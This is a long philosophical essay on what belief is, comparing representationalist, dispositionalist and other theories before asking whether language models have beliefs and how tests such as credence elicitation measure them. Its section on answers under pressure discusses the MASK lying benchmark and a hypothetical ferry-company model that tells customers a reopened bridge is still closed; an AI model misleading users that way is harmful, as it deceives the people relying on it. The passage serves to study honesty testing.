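Schwitzgebel concedes in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that representationalism is probably the dominant view among philosophers. It fits the common idea, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the mind in some sense contains beliefs. On this view, each neighbour has an inner state that carries the content that the bridge is closed and is available for reasoning and action. When the friend asks how to get across, Rosa's state combines with her wish to help and her knowledge of Portuguese to produce an answer in Portuguese. The signer's state combines with her knowledge of a sign language to produce a signed answer.

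This view predicts that the same belief can produce different movements. It also easily explains how a bilingual woman can hear news in Portuguese and pass it on in Mandarin a minute later, since she has stored one content and can express it in two ways.

The ferryman who hopes that the bridge is closed has an inner state with the same content as hers, so something other than content must make hers a belief. The usual answer is functionalism, the view that a state's typical causes and effects make it a belief, a hope or a pain. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a version in which psychologists discover the relevant causes and effects, some of which would surprise most people. They think the popular metaphor of a "belief box" has misled critics. Jerry Fodor used it to separate an attitude from its content, so that the same representation could be in the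 belief box or the desire box, and not to claim that all of a person's beliefs are in one place.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think these representations are roughly like sentences, but Moore and Botterill think many beliefs have other formats. People know what rosemary smells like and can recognise a friend's face, but would struggle to put either into words, and a taxi driver's knowledge of a city may be more like a map. If so, the signer might store a map with a gap where the bridge is, while Rosa stores something like a sentence. Their beliefs would then have the same content but differ even in the form in which they are stored.

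### What makes the contents the same

If two people's inner states can differ in form, we need to know why they count as having the same content. Looking at neurons won't settle this. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the project of matching each belief with a kind of brain state "totally dead", because no such generalisations seem to exist. A representationalist who listed the brain states that count as believing that the bridge is closed would need a rule for extending the list. The obvious rule is that each state must mean that the bridge is closed, and the list of movements needed the same rule.

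So representationalism needs a separate theory of content. One family of theories explains a state's content in terms of its causes. Roughly, a state carries the content that a cow is present if a cow's presence would normally cause it. This seems promising for Rosa and the signer, who each formed their belief because the council closed the same bridge. But a horse on a dark night can also make someone think "cow", and the theory has to explain why the state doesn't mean "cow or horse on a dark night". Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Causal theories also have difficulty with beliefs about prime numbers, because prime numbers don't cause anything.

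Ruth Millikan and others appeal to biological function instead. A heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. In the same way, an inner state might have its content because of the conditions in which similar states helped in the past. This resembles Ramsey's treatment of the chicken and the caterpillars, but adds evolution or learning.

On a third approach, a state's content depends on how people reason with it. This suits mathematics, since the mathematicians draw similar conclusions from the belief that there is no largest prime. But Ani, who thinks whales are fish, and Sanjay, who doesn't, draw different conclusions from "salmon are fish", and probably no two people reason from any belief in exactly the same way. Defenders of the theory therefore need to explain which differences matter.

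None of these theories is generally accepted, so representationalism explains how the same content can lead to different movements more convincingly than it explains what it is for two people to share a content.

### The dispute over stored representations

Schwitzgebel has argued that representationalism handles cases like Geraldine's badly, because a representation is either in the mind or not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that people keep beliefs in separate stores, and that beliefs in different stores may contradict each other. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used these beliefs on different occasions and never put them together. Likewise, Geraldine may have stored both the belief that Adam smokes marijuana and the belief that he doesn't, with different situations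 activating each one.

Moore and Botterill add that Schwitzgebel groups together cases that need different explanations. Someone who can remember an old friend's name only when he sees it on a list has trouble retrieving a belief. Antonio, who feels sure of a higher power in church but argues like an agnostic elsewhere, has conflicting beliefs. Ben, who set off towards the closed bridge after reading the email about it, may have followed a habit while half awake. This criticism is fair if Schwitzgebel says only that each of them partly matches a stereotype. But he also distinguishes several patterns, including partial forgetting and self-deception. The representationalists add hypotheses about the mechanism behind each pattern, which is useful if the hypotheses are true.

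Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue from experiments. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by saying that the second group represents the task in a form that includes negation, which takes longer to process. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to sort slowly, but this only restates the result.

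In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith had people do a boring task, turning knobs, and then asked them to tell the next participants that it had been fun. They paid some of these people 20 dollars to lie and others one dollar. Those paid one dollar said afterwards that they had liked the task more than the others did. The standard explanation is that 20 dollars was a good excuse for lying. People who had lied for almost nothing felt uncomfortable about it, and got rid of the discomfort by coming to believe that the task was fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take findings like this to show that beliefs are real inner states, governed by laws that ordinary people don't know.

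These results suggest that the mind contains structured representations, but they don't settle whether such a representation *is* the belief or only helps to produce the pattern that we call believing. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel says he could accept that stored representations explain why people have the dispositions they do. He would still say that the dispositions are what make someone a believer.

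He doubts, though, that the mind stores contents as simple as "there's a beer in the fridge", and he presents his opponents with a dilemma. If they say that anything with the right dispositions thereby stores the representation, they are dispositionalists who use misleading language. If they make specific claims about how the mind works, those claims could easily be false. Schwitzgebel (2023) raises three problems for the second option in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, his chapter for *The Nature of Belief* (2026).

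One task is to say which representations cause a given action. When the signer turns away from the river, the cause might be a state with the content "the bridge is closed", "nobody can cross here", or "the only way is past the mill". A representationalist of the kind Schwitzgebel attacks must hold that some of these states were active and others weren't.

Another is gradual change. In *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, a set of lecture slides on the chapter, Ludwig describes the chapter's example of a student who learns that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated Gaozi in a certain passage, and gradually forgets this over decades. If she eventually loses the representation, it must disappear at some moment, but nothing in her gradual forgetting corresponds to that moment.

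The third problem concerns beliefs that people have never put into words. Schwitzgebel published this part of the chapter as *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). Cynthia believes that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door. She presumably also believes many related things, such as that there are fewer than five bottles there and that there is cheap beer in the kitchen. If such beliefs can vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion of them. Even if Cynthia stored only 1% of them, she would need ten million representations about her beer.

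Representationalists usually reply that a person stores a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest, which they call tacit beliefs. Schwitzgebel answers that people can quickly derive many things that they don't yet believe. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can soon work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but hardly anyone believed it before doing the sum.

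Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum proposed a way to tell stored beliefs from derived ones. Other things being equal, someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than they confirm that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that other things are not always equal, because recalling an old password can take longer than working out something one has never considered. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate such effects from the time it takes to understand the questions.

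His argument is strong against a theory that requires a separate stored sentence for most beliefs. It is weaker against Moore and Botterill, because one map can contain very many facts about a town without listing any of them. But if the signer has only a map with a gap in it, no separate item in her head represents the fact that the bridge is closed. We count her as believing it because of what she can do with the map, which sounds rather like Schwitzgebel's own view.

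Moore and Botterill's main objection is that most beliefs have no stereotype. Like Chisholm, they stress that a belief affects behaviour only together with the rest of a person's mind. Socrates, for example, believed that his cup contained hemlock and drank it anyway. The usual examples, such as beliefs about beer and umbrellas, work only because most people share certain preferences. Believing that it is half past six in the morning might make someone leap out of bed or go back to sleep. Believing that Napoleon died on St Helena seems to involve little more than a readiness to say so to people one wants to inform. They compare Schwitzgebel's approach to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by various means of transport, and then treating limping as an exception.

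This comparison is good, but the conclusion that such beliefs have no typical dispositions goes too far. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would be surprised to read that he died in Paris, and would infer that he didn't die in France. Moore and Botterill would say that these are effects of the belief, and that the belief itself is stored information.

### Hacker's rejection of both sides

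Hacker, who rejected Hume's feeling theory, thinks that belief is neither a disposition nor an inner state. One of his arguments is that it is odd to say, "I believe that the bridge is closed, but it isn't." If Rosa's words "I believe that the bridge is closed" described her tendencies, this remark should make sense, just as "I keep acting as if the bridge were closed, but it isn't" does. It should also make sense if her words described her brain, since a record in a brain can be wrong. In fact Rosa would be contradicting herself, because by saying that she believes the bridge is closed, she commits herself to its being closed.

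He also points out that believing is unlike typical mental states, such as being cheerful or in pain. Those states unfold over time, and sleep or distraction can interrupt them, but nobody asks whether Rosa's belief continued uninterrupted through the night.

On this approach, the three neighbours have the same belief, so they are all right if the bridge is closed and all wrong if it is open. They need not have anything else in common, just as two people can each owe the council forty pounds without being alike in any other way.

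The argument from the odd remark is not decisive. "Rosa believes that the bridge is closed, but it isn't" makes sense, although it makes the same claim about Rosa that she would make about herself. The oddity may therefore come from what people do when they speak about their own beliefs, rather than from what a belief is. Hacker's view also doesn't explain how one conversation gave the bilingual woman the ability to warn people in two languages. He could reply that she learned something, and that neuroscientists can investigate how her brain made this possible. This reply is consistent, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped that a theory of belief would help to explain such things.

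### Whether a belief must explain behaviour

Everyone in this debate can agree that Rosa took the long way round because she believed the bridge was closed, but they disagree about what kind of explanation this is.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that explaining an action by a belief identifies a cause of the action. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile, since something also has to hit it. Similarly, they argue, a disposition to act needs a mental event to trigger it, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. On their view, this would be either a representation or a jumble of different brain states, and a jumble would make it hard to see how beliefs lead to behaviour so reliably. Schwitzgebel also can't easily deny that beliefs cause anything, because his stereotypes include drawing conclusions,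 and they think that when someone draws a conclusion from a belief, that belief causes another.

But they accept that dispositions can explain things in a less demanding way. Knowing that a woman is conscientious helps us understand why she has no credit card debt, even though her conscientiousness is not a separate object that makes her pay her bills. A dispositionalist can say that Rosa's belief explains her detour in this sense. If we know what she believes, we know that the detour was no accident, and that she will probably do the same tomorrow and warn her sister.

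Interpretationists disagree about how beliefs explain actions. Davidson thought that the beliefs and desires that give a person's reasons for acting also cause the action, though he denied that any strict laws connect them. Dennett places more emphasis on the pattern that makes actions predictable. Hacker denies that we state causes at all when we give a person's reasons. If "because" in the sentence about Rosa has to name a separate inner cause, representationalism has a clear advantage. If it can also place her action in a pattern, the other views can explain it too.

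### Whether dispositions settle what someone believes

*Brains and Behavior* by Putnam describes a community of "super-Spartans", whose adults have trained themselves not to wince, scream or show any other involuntary sign of pain. They feel pain and dislike it, and will say so calmly. Putnam also imagines "X-worlders", who suppress even talk of pain and whose children are born with the same discipline. He suggests that scientists might find out about the pain by detecting waves from X-worlders' brains and decoding their unspoken thoughts. If the story makes sense, someone can be in pain while behaving just like a person who is not.

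It is hard to tell a similar story about belief in general. To hide his pain, an X-worlder has to believe that other people might notice it and that screaming would disgrace him. He acts on these beliefs when he keeps his face still, so his behaviour shows a good deal of what he believes. He could hide a particular belief, such as that the bridge is closed, by walking up to the barriers every morning and pretending to be surprised. But somebody whose beliefs *never* affected his behaviour would be more like Strawson's weather watchers, who cannot act on their beliefs about the weather.

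Even the weather watchers are not a counterexample to broad dispositionalism. Schwitzgebel points out that they still have dispositions to feel and reason, and that their inability to act excuses the missing behaviour. If they lacked those dispositions too, we would have no reason to say they believed anything.

Philosophers disagree about whether two beings could be alike in *all* their dispositions, including those to feel and reason, and still differ in what they believe. Schwitzgebel thinks they could not. He imagines an alien, Alpha-1, who says there is beer in the fridge, goes there to get one, thinks about it in inner speech and would be surprised to find none. He thinks this should be enough for us to say that Alpha-1 believes there is beer there, whatever else goes on inside Alpha-1. Dennett would agree, because Alpha-1 is thoroughly predictable from the intentional stance. A representationalist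 has to allow that Alpha-1 might lack the belief, if nothing inside Alpha-1 carries that content in the right way. In humans, such an internal difference would probably affect some of their dispositions, perhaps how quickly they answer questions, so the disagreement has few practical consequences for ordinary believers.

Davidson thought that history matters as well. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) he imagines that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical double. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson denies that it recognises them, since it has never met them, or that it means anything by its words, since it never learned them. Many people find this hard to accept, and Swampman would behave just as a believer does.

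Another of Putnam's examples involves surroundings instead of history. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that its rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In Schwitzgebel's version, Wayne on Earth and Dwayne on Twin Earth are physical duplicates, apart from the water in their bodies. Many philosophers say that only Wayne has beliefs about water. The two men therefore seem to have the same dispositions but different beliefs. Schwitzgebel replies that their dispositions differ too, because only Wayne is disposed to regard a glass of water as the same stuff he drank as a child.

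He adds that which of their dispositions matter depends on why we are asking. If the two men were engineers on identical water-treatment projects and somehow changed places, their colleagues wouldn't need to worry, because both men have the same opinions about how to treat the liquid. Whether two people have the same dispositions therefore depends partly on how we describe the dispositions. Wayne and Dwayne are disposed to move in the same ways but to drink different things. Rosa and the signer move differently when they answer their friends, but both are disposed to say that the bridge is closed.

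## Attributing beliefs to AI systems from their outputs

A language model is an AI system that developers train to continue text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It can produce the sentence "the bridge is closed", though it has no lips or hands. Suppose the council puts one on its website and gives it the notice about the repairs. When people ask how to get across, the system now correctly directs them by way of the mill. Does it believe that the bridge is closed?

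A chatbot's outputs are text, but many systems can also use tools, so other programs carry out some of that text as commands. The council's system might email the bus company, redraw a route on a map or cancel a coach booking. Judging a system's beliefs from its outputs alone means using all of this, including any reasoning it writes out before its answer, but not the numbers inside the model. People judge one another's beliefs in much the same way, working out what Rosa believes from what she says and does without looking at her neurons.

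### Without a human body, but not without a reader

The different-movements objection removes one reason to deny that an AI system can have beliefs. If belief requires no particular type of movement, lacking a human mouth or hands doesn't rule it out. The objection doesn't show that a believer needs no body at all, since every believer might still need a body of some kind.

The same objection makes outputs harder to use as evidence of belief. The sounds *a ponte está fechada* ("the bridge is closed") show what Rosa believes only because of what they mean in Portuguese. The same is true of the characters an AI system outputs, and of its commands. The council's system, for example, can close a route by changing a 1 to a 0 in a database only because programmers have made 0 stand for "closed".

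Some philosophers doubt that the outputs of language models mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the outputs could have literal meanings only if the models had certain kinds of intentions, which they cannot plausibly have. On this view, the text on the council's website has no literal meaning, and readers who treat it as a message are like someone who treats marks left by the tide as one.

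Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from a more moderate idea, which they call bibliotechnism. Language models might be like photocopiers or printing presses, and even a sentence that nobody has written before might inherit its meaning from earlier human text. A photocopy of a council notice is meaningful even though the photocopier believes nothing. But Lederman and Mahowald think new names are a problem for this idea. If a model coins a name for something new, no earlier human use of that name can supply its meaning. One explanation of how the name gets its meaning would be that the model intends to refer to the thing, in which case the model would have a mind of some sort.

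Even if an AI system's outputs are meaningful, they may not show what anything believes. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a doctor who misspeaks. The doctor's words still have their usual meaning, and a nurse could act on them. So a reader who correctly understands a string of words can still be wrong to infer a belief behind it.

### A machine that cannot lie

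Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self* (1973), imagined a machine that prints out statements. It gathers information through sensors, stores it in inner states, and moves from some of these states to others by something like inference. It also distinguishes between what it puts forward as true and what it supposes for the sake of argument. Both its statements and the states that lead to them can be true or false. But Williams denied that these states were beliefs, and called them "B states" instead.

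Williams's reason was that the machine can't be insincere. A person can believe one thing and assert another, or keep quiet. The machine's inner state leads directly to its print-out, and if the two don't match, something has broken. Williams thought full-blown belief requires the ability to decide whether to say what one believes. For the same reason, he thought the machine made "assertions" only in a weak sense.

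Williams was much more willing to say that the machine *knows* things, such as when an aircraft leaves. People who ask who knows something usually want a reliable source, and a machine can be one. In his example, a woman having an affair tells her lover, "He knows." The lover would be absurd to reply that the man doesn't know because he only heard it from the gossip next door. She means that he has found out. In this sense the council's system could know that the bridge is closed without believing it, which contradicts the common view that knowledge is belief plus something more.

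Williams's condition seems too strict for belief in general, since a child too young to lie can surely believe that there is milk in her cup. He allowed that animals have beliefs in an "impoverished" sense, and noticed how much the person describing these beliefs contributes to their content. A dog may take a visitor for his master. Even if his master is the President of the United States, we wouldn't say that the dog took the visitor for the President. Williams suggests that we choose "master" because the dog's behaviour depends a great deal on somebody being his master and very little on anybody being President.

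A route planner that produces no sentences raises the same problem as the dog. If it never sends anyone over the bridge, we could describe it as treating the bridge as closed, very slow, or missing, and we would choose whichever description explained most of its routes. Williams thought that people's assertions show which concepts they use. A language model also produces sentences, but whether these are its assertions is part of the dispute.

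### Schwitzgebel's asterisk

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025), Schwitzgebel defends the view that a being's beliefs depend entirely on facts of a readily observable kind. If only behaviour counted, a being made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous as long as it always acted and reacted like a person who believes this. But Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experience and reasoning, which his stereotypes of believers include.

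Schwitzgebel defends ignoring internal machinery by asking why people care about beliefs. Suppose that Trina and Jordan both act, feel and reason as though plaid dungarees are hideous, but have very different internal machinery. We could say that Trina believes it and Jordan "schmelieves" it. But we would soon want a word for what they have in common, because we could use that to decide which birthday presents to avoid, and he thinks "belief" is already that word.

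Because his view gives conscious experience a role in belief, he thinks that a being with no experiences could at best be an in-between case of a believer, however well it behaved. He expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. In the meantime people will want to say what a system is likely to do, so he proposes the term "belief\*", which makes no claim about experience.

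A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently outputs this, or text with similar content, when someone asks. It should also do so when the fact bears on another question, rarely output the opposite, draw the obvious consequences, and continue to do all this unless it gets new evidence. These conditions still rely on a reader to judge which texts have similar content.

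In early 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that language models did not generally meet these conditions. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, gave the atomic number as 27, listed the elements in order, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. He accepted that models were stable enough on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, to have beliefs\* about it. Models have changed a great deal since then, so his examples are more useful for illustrating the standard than for describing current systems.

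He thinks robots will make such talk almost unavoidable. Suppose a nursing robot leaves some pills in a drawer, and somebody moves them while it is away. At pill time it rolls to the drawer, finds it empty, and produces the words "The pills are supposed to be here; did somebody move them?" The obvious explanation is that it believed they were still there. He expects people to drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce, and "believe" may eventually come to cover such machines. That forecast is plausible, but it wouldn't settle whether the robot has the kind of belief Rosa has.

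### For and against a literal reading

Interpretationists can set aside the question of whether a system has experiences. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Much depends on how accurate those predictions must be. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations, but treat whether they have robust dispositions to act as a separate question. For a chatbot, they think, the answer depends on whether its outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them.

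Systems that act over longer periods give an interpreter more behaviour to interpret. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant consists of a language model and a file that records, in ordinary sentences, what it has observed and plans to do. The program feeds important entries from the file back into the language model, which writes the next day's plan. One inhabitant started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting everyone and asking what activities they would like, then used their suggestions.

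Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say it would be very hard to explain these conversations without mentioning the party. They conclude that such agents have beliefs on every viable version of interpretationism and every viable dispositional theory that leaves out conscious experience. On Stalnaker's definition, even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that served its goals. Some readers will take this as a reason to attribute beliefs widely, and others as a reason to doubt the definition.

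The Smallville case is also unusually easy, because the experimenters wrote the goal into the program. To infer Samuel Johnson's beliefs from his standing in the rain, we need to know what he wanted, and we can't simply look up the goals of most AI systems, if they have any. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, warns that there is still little evidence about how memory, tools and action affect questions about the minds of these systems.

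In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that sophisticated language models such as ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They reject arguments against this view that start from low-level computation, which they say commit the "Just an X" fallacy. For each thing that critics say language models lack, such as a body or a connection between words and the world, they reply either that the models don't lack it or that thinking doesn't require it. They often point out how much human beings vary in the same respect. They deliberately leave aside whether the models are conscious.

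Murray Shanahan thinks that such claims take a figure of speech literally. According to Vogt's teaching slides, *Do AIs have beliefs?* (2024), Shanahan considers it tempting but anthropomorphic to say "the AI believes". Shanahan describes language models as "generative mathematical models of the statistical distribution of tokens" in human writing, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Cappelen and Dever would presumably say that this reasoning commits the "Just an X" fallacy, since an accurate description of Rosa's neurons wouldn't mention beliefs either.

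That reply is fair if Shanahan's description is supposed to prove that a language model can't have beliefs. But the description also gives a reason to be careful about treating a model's outputs as evidence of belief. People who say "I'm sure the bridge is closed" usually are sure, so their words are good evidence of what they believe. A system that learned to continue human text would produce such sentences whether or not it had any beliefs, because people write them so often.

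*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that fluent text doesn't show that there is a unified subject with stable beliefs, and that predicting the next token doesn't show that a system understands nothing. It recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably perform. This is good practical advice, but it sets aside the question about belief. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace these disputes about belief and understanding to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. If they are right, more outputs alone won't resolve the disputes.

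### Whether the tests measure belief

Researchers routinely report how confident a language model is about something. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether the methods behind these reports measure anything. They think that researchers mean the reports literally, and that language models plausibly have credences, or degrees of belief, though this is unproven. Even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to detect them.

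The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. A single answer therefore depends partly on chance, and the same question can produce "95%" one time and "80%" the next.

Another method is to ask many times and count. If 95 answers out of 100 name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the researcher infers a credence of about 0.95. But the person running the test can change the count with a setting called temperature. The network gives each token *k* a score *x*ₖ, and the temperature *T* affects how the scores become probabilities:

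*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*)

Suppose that "yes" scores 2, "no" scores 0, and every other token's score is negligibly low. At a temperature of 1, "yes" has a probability of 0.88. At a temperature of 2 it drops to 0.73, and at 0.5 it rises to 0.98. Nothing inside the network has changed, so these probabilities can't all be its credence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all tokens. This removes the distortion, but they say it still doesn't explain why the distribution of answers should reveal a degree of belief.

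A researcher can also measure the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling an answer. But this is the probability of a token, and different tokens can express a belief with the same content. "Sure" and "absolutely" would also affirm that Fincher directed the film, so perhaps we should add up the probabilities of all such words. Some probability goes to irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle", so perhaps we should divide by the total for all the words that mean yes or no. But this leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which also express attitudes to the claim, and nobody knows how to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The result can also change when the researcher rewords the question.

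This is the different-movements objection on a small scale. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" are different strings, and they are on one list because of what they mean.

Keeling and Street note that economists often understand credences differently, as quantities that can be inferred from a pattern of consistent choices. Ramsey's gambles work this way. The researchers they criticise had not collected this kind of evidence, but Smolin and Wilder now have.

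### One number behind sixteen answers

Alex Smolin, an economist, and Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, wanted to know whether attributing beliefs to a language model helps anyone to predict its outputs. They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- Doctors' decisions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given facts such as age, blood pressure and body mass index.
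- A game of deception: whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given the transcript so far.
- Science: whether people in one condition of a social science experiment scored higher on average than people in the other.

They collected 16 answers for each case. Three were judgements of likelihood: a number between 0 and 1, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were decisions. One was simply a choice of, for example, whether to screen the patient. The other 12 presented the same choice in three ways, each at four levels. For example, the system could be told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 if not, or told that missing a sick patient was 4 times as bad as screening a healthy one. If *p* is the probability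 of disease, someone who simply maximises expected points should take the bet when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 20%, so all three prompts call for the same decision.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret *z* as the system's degree of belief that, say, the patient has the disease. When the system reports a probability, the report varies randomly around *z*. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, they used this formula:

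log(Pr(yes) / Pr(no)) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* log(*z* / (1 − *z*)), with β*ⱼ* greater than 0

The condition on β*ⱼ* means that a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. The ratio of α*ⱼ* to β*ⱼ* fixes the value of *z* at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and a larger β*ⱼ* makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper. For example, if α*ⱼ* is 2.77 and β*ⱼ* is 2, the system says "yes" 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1, 50% when *z* is 0.2, and 94% when *z* is 0.5.

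These restrictions matter because one number could encode any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough. Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible curve and a version with two hidden numbers, but neither predicted noticeably better.

They estimated the α's and β's from some of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. In each test case they calculated *z* from the three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often they ranked two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

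The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. A higher *z* still made them more likely to answer "yes", but the relationship was noisy.

In a harder test, the researchers estimated the formula from two of the three ways of putting a choice, then used it to predict the system's decisions when they put the choice the third way. They also predicted decisions in a domain they had left out of the estimate, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the ranking scores stayed close to 1 and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation, so what an observer learned from these models' medical bets also applied to their votes in Werewolf. For the weaker models, accuracy dropped well below its earlier level.

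The weaker models also treated equivalent choices differently, often taking a bet only at a higher *z* than they followed an instruction with the same cut-off. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a cautious person might also avoid bets. They found hardly any such effect in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail. For the best models, a single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. At least on these tasks, this eases Keeling and Street's worry that one report is mostly luck, but it doesn't answer their question about whether the number is a mental state.

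The experiment falls well short of that, because a simple program could pass its main medical test. A spreadsheet could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from a formula and compare it with whatever cut-off the user types in. It would pass easily, since one number produces all its answers, but few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. Unlike the spreadsheet, the language models can handle new domains and new ways of putting a choice in ordinary prose. An interpretationist can reasonably count that in their favour, but someone who thinks that belief needs experiences, or an ability to lie, will not be persuaded.

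Smolin and Wilder accept this. They write that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that these are evidence of belief. They tested only single decisions about questions with two possible answers and leave longer tasks for later work. They also warn that language models may form and revise these states quite differently from people.

The experiment also relies on a reader, as Ramsey's gambles do. Smolin and Wilder could group "0.3", "somewhat unlikely" and "decline the bet" as expressions of one belief because they knew what the words meant and which prompt had produced each output. With that knowledge, they found a simple rule connecting very different outputs. Nobody has found such a rule for the Portuguese sounds and the signs, but a strict behaviourist couldn't use Smolin and Wilder's rule, because it starts from meanings.

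It is also unclear what the beliefs would belong to. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, and asked for probabilities after each. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which line of reasoning came before. If these are beliefs, two conversations with the same model can involve somewhat different ones, much as two people with the same education can disagree about a patient.

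### Answers under pressure

Williams's machine could print only what its inner state determined. Language models are different, at least on the surface, since a user can get one to write an advertisement full of claims it would contradict if asked plainly. The MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025) tests for lying by comparing what a model outputs under pressure to mislead with what it answers without that pressure.

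Suppose the bridge has reopened and a ferry company uses a language model to sell tickets. When someone asks neutrally, the model outputs that the bridge is open. When its instructions are to fill the boats and a customer asks about the bridge, it outputs that the bridge is still closed. On this approach, the second answer counts as a lie because it conflicts with the first, whether or not the first is true. A model that wrongly answered "closed" both times would be inaccurate but not dishonest.

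This distinction is sensible and matches how we treat people. But Smolin and Wilder point out that MASK explicitly assumes that language models have beliefs which a test can bring out. A tester has to take the neutral answer as showing the belief, although it is an output like any other. The two answers also come from separate conversations, so if they conflict, the model might have changed its belief between them rather than hidden it. This is more worrying for uncertain questions, such as who the werewolf is, than for well-known facts.

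To be a lie, the answer under pressure must also be an assertion. An actor who says on stage that the bridge is closed isn't lying, and neither is a copywriter who drafts a slogan for a client to approve. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs and intentions, or can make assertions, in the sense that lying requires. Williams would add that a liar decides to say something other than what he believes. Two conflicting outputs show that the link between inner state and output is less direct than in his machine, but they don't show that anything made a decision.

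None of Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts gave the system a reason to mislead anyone, so their results don't show how it would behave if it had one. Their method suggests a better test than comparing two sentences, because it uses decisions as well as reports, as people did when they judged Ryle's skater. Suppose the ferry company's system also plans the route for the company's own van. If it tells customers that the bridge is closed but sends the van across the same morning, its decision agrees with its neutral answer and conflicts with what it told customers.

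## Whether a language model keeps the same belief across languages

Rosa doesn't speak Mandarin, so to find out whether she shares the Mandarin speaker's belief about the bridge, we have to compare two people with different brains and histories. Many language models can answer in dozens of languages, so researchers can ask one system the same question in Portuguese and then in Mandarin. They can also start a new conversation each time so that the first answer doesn't affect the second, whereas a bilingual person would remember the first answer.

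### Scoring agreement

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, used incomplete sentences such as "Steve Jobs worked for", each with about ten possible endings. They kept only the sentences that they had in every language, along with all the endings. For each language, they ranked the endings by the probability the model gave them.

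Their score compares two rankings from the top down. Suppose there are only three endings: Apple, Google and Nintendo. Let *P*₁ be 1 if both rankings have the same ending at the top and 0 if they don't. *P*₂ is the share of the top two that they have in common, and *P*₃ the share of the top three. Then

agreement = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + *w*₃*P*₃.

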